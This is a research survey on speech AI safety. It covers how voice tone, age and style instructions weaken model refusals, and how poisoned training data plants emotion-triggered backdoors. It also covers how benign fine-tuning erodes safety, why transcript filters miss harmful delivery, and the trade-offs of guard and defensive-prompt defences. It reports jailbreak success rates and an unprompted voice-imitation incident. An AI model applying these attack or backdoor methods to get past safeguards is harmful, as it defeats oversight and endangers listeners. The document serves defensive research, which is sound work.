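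Children's voices were the most successful in this study and elderly voices the least, whereas Li and colleagues had earlier found the reverse on four models. In their study the child asked the harmful question, which might make a model more cautious than it would be here, where the child said something harmless alongside a typed request. Even so, the conflict is a problem for any theory that high or low voices weaken refusals in general.

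Wang and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Adding a recording lowered the refusal margin and, in the later layers, moved the activations away from the refusal direction. Copying activations from a run with audio into a text-only run collapsed the margin, and copying them the other way restored it. This is stronger causal evidence than Qian and Li's patching because the intervention worked in both directions. But the copied activations carry information about the whole recording, including its words, so the test does not isolate the effect of tone.

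The margin also fell for the strong jailbreak attempts, even though they succeeded less often, so a weaker lean towards refusal can't explain all the results. If the audio did hinder strong attempts, it may have made the model both less ready to refuse and less able to follow the jailbreak's complicated wording.

General disturbance would explain that combination best. Anger also had opposite effects in Feng and colleagues' tests with spoken requests, making MiniCPM-o less safe and SALMONN 7B safer. A training gap is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, since safety training probably includes few typed requests accompanied by unrelated speech, but it doesn't by itself predict that strong attacks will get weaker. The results for urgent and cheerful voices give mixed support for a social response, which can't explain why an ordinary voice had most of the effect. Mishearing can't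 explain the results with typed requests, though it could still contribute when the harmful request itself is spoken.

### What training can do to refusals

A model can learn to make its refusals depend on how a recording sounds. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, showed this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned training data and later activates with a trigger. They trained three audio-native models to answer harmful requests when a certain feature was present and refuse them otherwise. An emotional trigger worked more than 90% of the time when 3% of the training examples contained it. With 5%, it worked on every request in the team's own test set, and the models still refused at least 98% of harmful requests without it. A change in volume almost never worked as a trigger. The "emotion" may not be the same as expressive speech,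 because Lin and colleagues define it as a faint signal added to the recording. But software that removes non-speech sounds cut the success of a background-noise trigger to about 1% and left the emotional one working 76% of the time, so the emotional trigger was probably at least partly in the voice. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a similar attack on text models that uses an emotional writing style. Both attacks rely on deliberate poisoning, so neither is evidence that ordinary training links emotion to compliance.

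Ordinary training can still weaken refusals by accident. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) gave three audio-native models further training on harmless spoken questions. Before this training, Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of AdvBench requests. That rose to 87.1% after training on the quarter of the harmless examples closest in meaning to harmful requests, compared with 5.4% after training on a random quarter. Choosing the examples closest in sound to harmful requests raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 0.2% to 23.5%, but lowered that of Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 from 7.7% to 2.9%. The audio encoders did not change during training, so the damage must have occurred later in the models. In the two models that the team examined, the refusal signal weakened in the language model's later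 layers. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but stopped refusing. A written safety instruction brought harmful answers on AdvBench close to zero, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse. This supports the view that refusals learned from text can be fragile when the input is speech. But the harmful test requests all came from one ordinary text-to-speech system, so the experiment does not show whether an expressive voice would have exposed the same weakness before the extra training.

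## What happens when a user asks the model to speak in a particular way?

Researchers have studied models' spoken output much less than their spoken input. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether a style instruction can get a model to read aloud text it would otherwise refuse, so there is less evidence for this route past safety training than for the first. There is better evidence that the way acceptable words are spoken can make them demeaning or sexual, and a safety check on the words alone would let such a recording through.

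A request for a particular delivery could go wrong in three ways. In the earlier notation, the user gives a speech model words x and a style s, and the model turns them into audio.

| Failure | What happens | What a transcript of the recording shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed refusal | The model refuses to read x plainly but reads it when the user adds s | Harmful words |
| Harmful delivery | x is acceptable, but s makes it threatening, demeaning or sexual | Acceptable words |
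| Added sound | The model adds a scream, a moan or another sound that is not a word | The words without the sound |

### How often speech models refuse to read harmful text

A style instruction can only get past a refusal if the model would otherwise refuse. Chen and colleagues measured how often models refuse, using 413 hateful English comments from YouTube and Reddit and 881 harmful Chinese texts from social media. They asked five models to read every text aloud ten times, with no attempt at disguise.

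| Model | English: tries refused (%) | English: texts refused all ten times (%) | Chinese: tries refused (%) | Chinese: texts refused all ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0 | 80.1 | 36.1 | 6.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 42.8 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Google's conventional model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IndexTTS (conventional) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

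gpt-4o-mini-tts refused more than two fifths of Chen and colleagues' attempts with the English comments, although they describe it as a model that voices any text. It still refused much less often than GPT-4o-mini-audio, from which they say OpenAI developed it. They suggest that the extra training weakened its refusals, which would fit Roh and colleagues' finding that further training on harmless material can make audio-native models less safe.

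GPT-4o-mini-audio refused far fewer of the Chinese texts than the English ones. Chen and colleagues think the model had less safety training in Chinese, but the two sets contain different material, so the Chinese texts may have been less likely to provoke a refusal.

Chen and colleagues then got past many of these refusals by hiding the harmful words from the models' safety checks. None of their methods relied on emotion, pace or emphasis. They came closest to testing delivery when they compared four of GPT-4o-mini-audio's preset voices, using one of their attacks on the English comments. The differences were minor, with the two male voices drawing slightly fewer refusals than the two female ones, perhaps because the safety training included different amounts of each. This comparison tested the choice of speaker, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse less often if the user asked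 the same speaker to sound angry or tender.

### Testing a style instruction against a refusal

The missing experiment would compare how often a model refuses to read the same harmful sentences with and without a style instruction. Chen and colleagues' results show that such a test could easily mislead. With no style instruction, gpt-4o-mini-tts refused 42.8% of tries with the English comments, but it refused only 13.6% of the comments all ten times, so the other 86.4% got past it at least once. Someone who tried ten emotions on each comment and counted any success could therefore report a success rate of about 86% even if the emotions had no effect.

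The wording of the instruction can also make it hard to tell whether the requested voice had any effect. "Read this slowly, in a low voice" describes only a sound, but "Read this like the villain in a film" also gives the model a fictional reason to comply, and fiction was very effective in Yu and colleagues' tests. If the villain instruction worked, the story alone could be the reason.

Asking for a particular delivery could make a model either more or less likely to refuse. Training a model to follow style instructions rewards it for doing as the user asks. *FlexiVoice* (2026), which describes a text-to-speech model that takes written directions, gives a training example in which the instruction asks for a sentence in an angry tone. The preferred answer is an angry recording, and the rejected answer is a sad one by the same speaker. Thousands of pairs like this would teach a model to match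 the requested emotion, but not that some requests deserve a refusal. On the other hand, asking for a hateful comment to be read with contempt makes the user's purpose plainer than just asking for it to be read, so a safety-trained model might be more likely to refuse.

### Checking the words before and after release

When a model fails to refuse, somebody can still check the recording. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of check on harmful speech from their attacks, using 62 sentences that each contained one harmful word.

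The more successful approach looked for harmful words. In one version, meant for platforms that host audio, speech-recognition software transcribed the finished recording and OpenAI's moderation service classified the text. This caught at least 66% of the harmful recordings from each attack. But users can alter a recording before uploading it, and the detection rate fell sharply when the researchers altered recordings in a way that caused transcription errors.

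In the other version, the company that runs the speech model checks the words before the user receives the audio, so the user can't have tampered with the recording. Many audio-native models produce text alongside their speech, so the company doesn't need to transcribe anything. This check caught between 57% and 93% of cases, depending on the method of concealment. Chen and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI's models did not include one. OpenAI had written in the *GPT-4o System Card* that it ran such a check on ChatGPT's speech to block certain high-severity categories. The two accounts may concern different products, or the test sentences may have fallen outside those categories.

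Chen and colleagues also tested whether AASIST2, then the top detector in a public ranking, could identify the speech as synthetic. It classified no more than 25% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's recordings as fake. It did better on recordings from a cascaded system with a conventional voice model, but still detected no more than 70%.

These percentages depend on the cut-off score the detector uses to label a recording fake. To reduce that dependence, the researchers added 10,000 recordings of real people and calculated the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector mislabels equal shares of real and synthetic recordings. Random guessing gives 50%, but the rate for GPT-4o-mini-audio was above 75%, so the detector tended to score its speech as more genuine than the human recordings. Even a perfect detector would only establish that a voice was synthetic, which is also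 true of legitimate recordings such as machine-narrated audiobooks.

The moderation scores and the study's own toxicity scores were both based only on the words, so a sentence would get the same scores in a bored voice as in a furious one.

### When the voice does the harm

"Say hello to your family for me" is an ordinary way to end a phone call. It sounds friendly when someone says it briskly, with a lively pitch and the stress on "hello", but it sounds like a threat if the same person says it quietly and slowly, with a flat pitch and a pause before "your family". A speech model that uses the second delivery sounds threatening even though it reads a polite sentence exactly as written.

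The sound alone also doesn't determine whether a recording is harmful. An actor might want the menacing version for a thriller, while a loan shark might send the same file to someone who owes money. The harm depends on who receives the recording and what they know about the sender, and a speech model usually has no reliable information about either.

The best evidence that delivery alone can make speech harmful comes from *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, ToxiAlert-Bench, contains 32,561 English clips totalling about 61 hours. Two experts independently labelled each clip as safe or harmful, and decided whether any harm came from the words, the voice or both. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), and they resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 6,953 clips harmful only in their words, 6,728 only in their voice and 2,551 in both.

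About two fifths of the clips are synthetic. For these, Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o write emotionally charged sentences on themes such as psychological horror and subtle sexual tension, without explicit language. They then used DubbingX, a commercial voice generator, to voice each sentence as a character whose way of speaking seemed likely to bring out the harmful meaning. Such a product can evidently turn words that look acceptable into speech that experts consider harmful.

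But the dataset doesn't show how much of the harm came from the voice. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to evoke horror or sexual tension, so some might have been unsettling in any voice. Ba and colleagues did not design the collection to pair each sentence with a neutral reading, as a matched-text test would. They also chose characters from a menu instead of writing style instructions, and they did not measure whether a safety-trained model would refuse.

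"Harmful" is a broad label here as well. Ba and colleagues found that the voice alone regularly conveyed only three kinds of harm: sarcasm, horror and sexual content. Sarcasm between friends is usually harmless, and horror is a popular genre, so a developer would not want to block all 6,728 clips. The dataset also includes threats, but the voice alone did not regularly convey them. There is therefore little evidence so far for cases like a menacing "Say hello to your family for me," although they are easy to imagine.

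Delivery could also make a false claim more convincing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice features, more than 100 outside testers looked for ways to misuse the model. They got it to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories, and they worried that listeners would find these more persuasive if the user told the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI measured how persuasive the voice was in a study of more than 3,800 people in the United States. Audio clips from GPT-4o shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero. OpenAI reports no comparison of an emphatic reading with a plain one, so it is still unknown whether the testers were right about delivery.

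### Sounds that are not words

If a user asks for a sound with a tag such as "[laughs]", a filter that reads the script can detect the request but can't determine how the result will sound. A sound that the model adds unprompted won't appear in the script or in an ordinary transcript of the recording.

Developers have known about this gap since at least 2024. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o, but said in a footnote to the system card that the restrictions were "not designed to include nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects", such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It also reported some evidence that GPT-4o refused to make sound effects in general, but gave no figures. Ba and colleagues note that moaning can convey explicit sexual content without any words for a text filter to catch. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists sexual sounds and screams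 of distress among the risks specific to audio.

During early testing, GPT-4o also changed its voice without being asked. It shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice resembling the tester's. A transcript would include the shout but not the change of voice. OpenAI describes such incidents as rare, and it added a classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one during speech and stops the output if they differ. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. A company can therefore monitor the sound of a model's speech as well as the words, at least to check that the model is using the approved voice.

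Speech models can make non-verbal sounds, and at least one developer's filters did not cover them. It is unknown how often current models produce harmful sounds or how often they refuse.

### The case for frightening voices

Many legitimate users need a model to sound frightened, cruel or furious. Google Cloud demonstrates its emotion tags with a scene of explorers creeping through a temple, with lines tagged in turn for caution, anxiety, relief, alarm and panic. Willison tested gpt-4o-mini-tts on a detective story with one passage to be whispered and another to be read in a panic. A model that refused to produce distressed voices couldn't perform either script.

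Audiobooks, one of the uses recommended in Google's developer guide *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, raise the same issue. In dubbing, the delivery is part of the translation. If an actor threatens somebody in the original film and the dubbed voice sounds pleasant, the scene no longer makes sense. Game developers may need thousands of lines from villains and victims, many of which would look alarming outside the story.

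Assistive speech is the strongest case for allowing angry or demeaning delivery, because the user is talking to real people rather than writing fiction. Someone who cannot speak and relies on a synthetic voice may need to warn a child, swear at a stranger or be sarcastic with a friend. A rule against such delivery would deny them ways of speaking that other people have.

It would also be hard to reserve particular tones for legitimate users. Google Cloud suggests using pacing and expressive tags in bank messages, including credit-card fraud alerts, and a scammer impersonating a bank would want the same tone.

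LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* bans the promotion of harassment, self-harm and misinformation, among other things, but explicitly exempts purely fictional contexts, such as violent speech by a character in a book, game or film. The exemption suits writers and game studios, but it is harder to apply to a recording than to a written story, because a user can cut a threatening line out of its scene and send it without any sign that it was fiction.

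### What developers prohibit

Developers' rules mostly cover content and purpose, and few mention tone. OpenAI came close to a rule about tone in 2024, when it restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought such material might be "more evocative or harmful" in audio than in text. But it enforced the restriction by checking a transcript of the user's request for erotic or violent language, so the rule covered how the speech sounded only when the wording of the request was itself erotic or violent.

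OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety in the same way. It converted written tests to speech, played them to the model and scored the text of the replies, except where it had to evaluate the audio directly, as with changes of voice. GPT-4o gave acceptable replies in almost every case, and slightly more often in audio than in text. These scores are good evidence that refusals carried over from text to speech, but they don't measure delivery, since a polite sentence spoken in a menacing voice would have passed. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live still relies partly on transcripts for its safety checks.

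Google's documents follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a conversational audio model, names six kinds of harmful content:

- sexual abuse and exploitation of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

Several of these could apply to a recording whose harm comes from the voice, but the card doesn't discuss delivery or report any tests of it. Of the three kinds of harm that Ba and colleagues regularly found in the voice alone, the list clearly covers only sexual content.

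For its text-to-speech models, Google emphasises making audio identifiable as AI-generated. Everything that Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS produces contains an inaudible watermark, called SynthID, that software can later detect. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* presents this as a protection against misinformation. The watermark could expose a fake recording of a politician, but it would do little for someone who receives a threat, because a synthetic threat is just as frightening.

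Google also uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse. The examples in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* concern the user's purpose, such as running a scam or breaking the law. Occasionally the company withholds a capability altogether. Its video model Gemini Omni Flash can change what people in a video say, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* says the company is restricting this while it works out how to release it safely. The main worry is presumably that users could make real people appear to say things they never said, since the restriction is on changing speech and not on any particular tone.

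ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* may be the policy best suited to dealing with harmful delivery. The current version, from October 2026, covers the audio users create as well as the text they submit. The company reviews possible violations "in context", considering the content's purpose and the surrounding circumstances. A reviewer could therefore allow the menacing "Say hello to your family for me" in a film but act against a user who sent it to a debtor. However, someone would first have to notice or report the recording, and the script would give them no reason to check it.

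## Why is expressive speech hard to filter?

A filter that reads only a transcript can't respond to tone of voice. A filter that processes the audio can, but a panicked or angry voice is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because most people who sound that way are doing nothing wrong. One of the most thorough audio filters published so far checks for gunshots, screams and children's voices, but has no category for tone.

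### Same words, same verdict

If T(a) is the transcript of a recording a, and f is the classifier that labels the transcript safe or harmful, two recordings with the same transcript get the same label:

if T(a₁) = T(a₂), then f(T(a₁)) = f(T(a₂))

This follows from the design, so a better classifier can't change it. The friendly and menacing versions of "Say hello to your family for me" must either both pass or both fail. A developer would presumably let both pass, since the sentence is almost always harmless.

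Adding a note such as "[menacingly]" to the transcript would give the classifier information about tone. But other software would have to produce that note from the recording, which involves all the difficulties of judging tone.

### When the words are enough

The argument is much weaker when the request itself is harmful. All 95 of Qian and Li's requests were harmful as written, so a filter that recognised one in a calm voice would also recognise it in a panicked voice, provided the transcripts matched. Panic weakened the model's own refusals, but it would not affect a separate filter that received only text, or a check on the text of the model's answer.

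On this route, delivery matters only if the filters are absent or weak. The word checks in Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, missed up to 43% of harmful recordings.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measured how much a text filter depends on an accurate transcript. The researchers took 100 harmless spoken conversations and replaced one turn at a time with a harmful one, at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 variants. Several models then scored each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The researchers defined a model's sensitivity as the average drop in its score at the severity level where that drop was smallest.

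A text-only Llama model had a sensitivity of 0.457 with perfect transcripts, while the best of the three audio-native models in the same comparison reached 0.280. With automatic transcripts, Llama's sensitivity fell to between 0.28 and 0.29, even though the speech recognisers got only 2 to 5% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. Such a small number of errors can hide the harm because it often lies entirely in a few words.

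Delivery could get a request past a transcript filter in the same way, if whispering or shouting made the recogniser mishear the word the filter needed to catch. The recognisers made more mistakes on the harmful turns than on the harmless ones (for the weaker recogniser, 5.3% of words against 3.0%). But the harmful turns differed in wording as well as emotion, so delivery may not have caused the extra mistakes.

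### No fixed line between tones

If the words are harmless, a filter has to judge the voice. Emotion has no natural cut-off, since a voice can be tense to any degree, and a pitch that signals alarm in one person can be ordinary for another. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* found that people judged emotion much better in conversations than in single sentences. It suggests one reason is that emotion changes during a conversation, so listeners can compare the voice with how it sounded earlier. A filter can't make that comparison when it receives a stranger's first sentence.

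Differences between languages add to the difficulty. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), a study of Mandarin, English and German, states that researchers do not understand well enough how prosody conveys emotion across languages. In *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Upadhyay, Busso and Lee (2025) attribute the difficulty of recognizing emotion across languages to differences in speech sounds and in how individual speakers express themselves. In Mandarin, pitch also distinguishes one word from another, so a detector trained on English could mistake ordinary pronunciation for emotion.

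Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *ToxicTone*, a collection of Mandarin speech in which listeners often disagreed with a text filter. They cut web recordings into 770,000 short clips and used a text classifier to keep the 52,000 or so whose transcripts looked most toxic. Native speakers who listened to these clips judged 68% of them harmless. Tone may explain some of this disagreement, but so may transcription errors or a classifier that reacts to swear words.

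The team then trained detectors on these labels. A detector that used only emotional features found 41% of the toxic clips, and 43% of the clips it flagged were harmless. A detector that combined emotion with words and other acoustic features found 63% of the toxic clips, and 35% of the clips it flagged were harmless. The team had selected nearly all the clips by their words, so the collection probably contains few examples of polite words in a hostile voice and may understate how much tone can contribute. The labels follow the majority of a small group of annotators, and the researchers acknowledge that people from other backgrounds might hear the clips differently.

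Ba and colleagues trained a detector called ToxiAlert on data that included harmless words spoken in harmful voices. On clips from the same collection that it had not been trained on, ToxiAlert separated harmful from safe speech 86.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4o's audio version. It was also far better at recognising when the harm lay in the voice, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 83.3%, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

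ToxiAlert did worse on another public collection of English speech. Its balanced accuracy was 72.3%, which is the average of the share of harmful clips it caught and the share of harmless clips it passed. Since it caught 80.9% of the harmful clips, it must have flagged about 36% of the clips labeled harmless. The labels depend only on the words, so some of the flagged clips may have had hostile voices. But ToxiAlert may also have learned quirks of its training data, where most of the clips harmful only in their delivery came from a single commercial voice generator.

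### Words, voice and setting together

A model that recognises a tone correctly still has to respond to it appropriately. The second part of *VoxSafeBench* takes requests that would be harmless from a calm adult in a quiet room and changes the voice or the background. For example, an agitated speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, and a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive off. The researchers reminded each model that voices and background sounds might matter, and counted a response as aware of the risk only if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user or declined.

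When speakers sounded angry, Gemini 3 Flash treated the anger as a reason for caution 20.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16.3%. The other six models did so 1.3% of the time or less. Part of the problem was that models often misidentified the emotion. When asked directly, the best model identified it correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for people. But even when the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was agitated, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose only to 32.0%.

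The test expects a model to calm the speaker down before answering, which is debatable because plenty of people are annoyed while cooking. Slurred speech before driving is a clearer danger, and some models showed an even wider gap between recognising it and acting on it. GPT-4o's audio version identified slurred speech 92.8% of the time but acted on it 2.7% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro identified it about as often and acted on it 76.1% of the time, so the gap is not inevitable. *ParaBridge* (2026) also gives seven examples in which a modified model responded to a child's voice or an emotional tone that the unmodified model largely ignored. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that such a change is possible but not how reliably it works.

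Slurring can also have an innocent cause. A person who has had a stroke may slur every sentence and still be able to look after a car. A filter would need more information about the speaker than one recording contains.

In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harm in short videos by combining all the available evidence. They collected 7,110 videos from platforms such as Douyin, Instagram and X. One category covers videos that promote harmful values without breaking an obvious rule, such as one that presents pregnancy as a reason to leave a partner. Their detector gave a vision-language model still frames, a transcript, and written descriptions of the speaker's emotion and the background sounds. The model first picked a likely kind of harm, then checked the video against detailed criteria for that harm.

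The emotion descriptions are meant to catch harmless-looking words spoken in a harmful way. Removing them lowered the detector's average F1 score across the five categories from 78.0% to 71.3%. This is only indirect evidence about tone, because the detector also had the pictures, and the harm often came from a combination of pictures, captions and speech. It is also unclear how accurate the descriptions were, because they came from Qwen-Audio, whose successor named the speaker's tone correctly only about a fifth of the time in Koduru and colleagues' test.

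Even with all this information, the detector found only 73 of the 172 videos in the subtle category, missing 58%. The same vision-language model without the team's additions found only 27. The detector also wrongly put 19 of the other videos, about 1%, in that category.

### What AudioGuard checks

Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard for recordings that are dangerous because of their sound as well as their words. They started with the published rules of more than 20 services, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch, and grouped the risks into four kinds:

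- harmful sounds other than speech, such as gunfire, sexual sounds and screams
- imitations of real people's voices
- combinations of voice and content, such as a child's voice with sexual material
- harmful words, in 15 categories that include fraud, self-harm and terrorism

AudioGuard makes two separate checks. SoundGuard takes the recording and gives each sound or voice on its list a score from 0 to 1. ContentGuard transcribes the recording and scores the text for each category of harmful content. A set of rules then combines the scores. A rule r applies if every score it mentions reaches its threshold:

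rule r applies if sₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound k in the rule, and cₗ ≥ τₗ for every content category l in the rule

Here s is a sound score, c is a content score and τ is the threshold. A rule against faked political speeches might flag a recording only if it scores high for both a public figure's voice and misinformation. It would not flag an impressionist telling jokes or an unknown person repeating a rumour. Each rule leads to an action, such as blocking the recording or sending it for review, and a company can change the rules without retraining either detector.

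To test AudioGuard, the team built AudioSafetyBench, which has 13,535 examples in English and translations of some of them into 16 other languages. It includes 4,275 harmless recordings that a crude filter might flag, such as news reports, safety training and film scenes with sirens, and an equal number of harmful ones. The team kept only examples on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the labels reliable but excludes the ambiguous cases that would be hardest to filter in practice.

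| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: voice and words both correct (%) | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| Speech: words only (%) | 93.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Sounds other than speech (%) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Average over seven test sets (%) | 87.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 |
| Time per recording (seconds) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

On the words alone, Gemini 3 was almost exactly as accurate as AudioGuard, so the large gap in the first row comes from identifying the voice. The models had to name the celebrity, and SoundGuard had a list of more than 6,000 public figures to choose from. The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own hardware and reached the other two models over the internet.

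Some of the accuracy figures are doubtful. On the speech test, AudioGuard and all five models in the comparison each got the same score for judging both the words and the voice correctly as for the voice alone. That would mean every system judged the words correctly whenever it identified the voice, including one that judged the words correctly only 52% of the time overall. On recordings made with ElevenLabs' voice generator, AudioGuard scored 89.0% on both parts together and 79.0% on the voice alone, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same recordings.

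AudioGuard does not detect tone. SoundGuard's list covers public figures, children's voices, and sounds such as gunfire, crashes, struggles and distress. A scream could trigger the distress label, but the list has no label for anger, menace, sarcasm or urgency. If an unknown adult said "Say hello to your family for me" as a threat, SoundGuard would flag nothing and ContentGuard would classify the sentence as harmless.

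Kang and colleagues could add a label for menace to SoundGuard, and their rules could combine it with other evidence. They would first need recordings that people agreed were menacing. They might also need a different encoder, because the current one is built to tell speakers apart, which it does better by ignoring changes in a speaker's mood.

### Judging speech as it happens

All of these tests used finished recordings. Filtering a live conversation involves a tradeoff between waiting for more evidence and acting in time. For example, someone who says "I'm going to kill him" may be about to add "if he's forgotten the tickets again".

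Waiting for a sentence to end is a bigger problem when filtering the model's speech than when filtering the user's. The single sentences in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* lasted 5.5 seconds on average. A filter that waits for such a sentence to end and then, like AudioGuard, takes another 1.4 seconds must either delay the speech by nearly seven seconds or let the listener hear it before the filter finishes checking it. A filter on the user's speech can usually wait until the user has finished, because the model hasn't answered yet. That is harder with a full-duplex system such as GPT-Live, which may already be answering.

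The verdict may also depend on how far along the conversation is. In Ivry and Watanabe's tests, the text-only Llama model's sensitivity differed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the harmful turn came first or last, a large difference given its overall sensitivity of 0.457.

### 90 hits and 30,000 false alarms

Suppose a voice service receives a million calls, 100 of which are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless calls. It will flag 90 attacks and 29,997 harmless calls, so only about one flagged call in 334 will be an attack.

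These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the details. As long as attacks are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags harmless calls. The table holds the number of hits at 90 and varies the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged calls that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,997 | 0.3% |
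| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47.4% |

Most flagged calls would be attacks only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless call in 11,000. None of the detectors of harmful delivery described here comes close to that. The short-video detector has the lowest false-positive rate, about 1% for its subtle category, but it missed more than half of the cases it was meant to detect.

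Human review would help, but people make mistakes. Ivry and Watanabe asked five people to rate 160 of their conversations. On average, the raters recognised 97.2% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Reviewers with the same error rates would confirm 87 of the 90 attacks in the example, but would also flag about 4,600 harmless calls. The raters may have been unusually suspicious because 100 of the 160 conversations were harmful. Reviewers who met one attack in every 334 calls might become less suspicious and miss more attacks.

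### Who gets flagged

The false alarms would fall unevenly on callers. Suppose 5% of harmless callers are upset, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 1% of the other harmless callers. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 3%. That figure alone doesn't show that an upset caller is 40 times as likely to be flagged as a calm one, or that upset callers account for about two thirds of the false alarms.

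Some of those callers will urgently need an answer, such as a parent whose child has just swallowed a cleaning product. The question may also contain alarming words, such as the name of a poison. A calm user who gets blocked can rephrase and try again, but a frightened parent may not be able to sound calm, and may not realise that their voice was the problem. People whose ordinary speech is loud, fast, flat or slurred would have the same trouble on every call.

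Transcript filters can also treat speakers unequally, because speech recognition works better for some accents than for others. *VoxSafeBench* discarded synthetic clips with more than 5% of the words transcribed wrongly, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% of those in Indian-accented English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese accents tested.

Attackers can choose how they sound. If a service blocked panicked voices, an attacker could whisper instead, which worked about three quarters as often as panic in Qian and Li's experiment. The service would still block people who were really panicking.

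## Which defences have been tried, and what do they cost?

The defences that stop the most attacks often make models refuse more harmless requests, and researchers have tested few of them on natural changes of delivery. In the broadest comparison, from May 2026, Feng and colleagues tried two defences on ten open audio-native models. Without a defence, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of plain harmful requests in a neutral voice. Framing the requests as fiction raised the rate to 37.6%, and trying 20 voices for each request raised it to 45.8%. A guard that checked the audio first cut the fiction rate to 16.2% but the 20-voice rate only to 44.1%. A defensive system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the request) cut the 20-voice rate to 9.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%.

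### Two defences on ten models

The guard, VoiceShield, is a classifier based on OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser. When it labels a recording malicious, the user gets a fixed refusal and the model never receives the request. The defensive prompt tells the model to refuse requests for harmful guidance and to answer harmless ones normally, even on sensitive topics.

| Test | No defence (%) | Guard (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
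|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful speech | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Fictional framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Harmful request hidden among harmless ones | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 audio edits | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

Most of the recordings behind the 45.8% were translations, and the voices differed in accent, age, gender and speed as well as tone, so the figure does not measure the effect of tone alone. Audio edits such as echo and pitch changes, also with 20 tries per request but all in English, succeeded 22.3% of the time. Translation may explain much of the gap. The voice styles included sad, excited and whispering, but not panicked or angry.

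Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard is brittle when attackers search through many voices. Their other figures suggest a simpler problem, which is that the guard missed about three quarters of the plainly harmful requests even in a neutral voice. It appears to have blocked about 40 of the 200 unmodified requests, and around 16 of those 40 appear to have been harmless. It did far better when the wording resembled a jailbreak.

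The defensive prompt increased false refusals much more on some models than on others. On Fun-Audio-Chat, it cut the success of the many-voice attack from 44% to 13%, while false refusals rose from 14% to 26%. On Voxtral Small, success fell from 66% to 5%, but false refusals rose from 1% to 51%. On the smaller of two MOSS-Audio models, success instead rose from 12% to 22%, and false refusals rose from 56% to 75%. A developer would therefore have to test the prompt on each model.

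All the harmless requests were in the same neutral male voice, so the false-refusal rates don't show how often the models would refuse a harmless caller who sounded upset.

### A guard that scores tone

Qian and Li did measure that cost when they tried their own defence, Pro-Guard, on Qwen2-Audio. Pro-Guard combines three signals: how risky the words are, how unusual the prosody is, and how likely the model seems to give a harmful answer. The full version estimates the third partly from the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer. The lite version doesn't use those probabilities, so it can work with models available only through an API.

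The table compares both versions with two noise-based defences. The attack is the six-delivery test described earlier, and the harmless requests are 500 emotional recordings.

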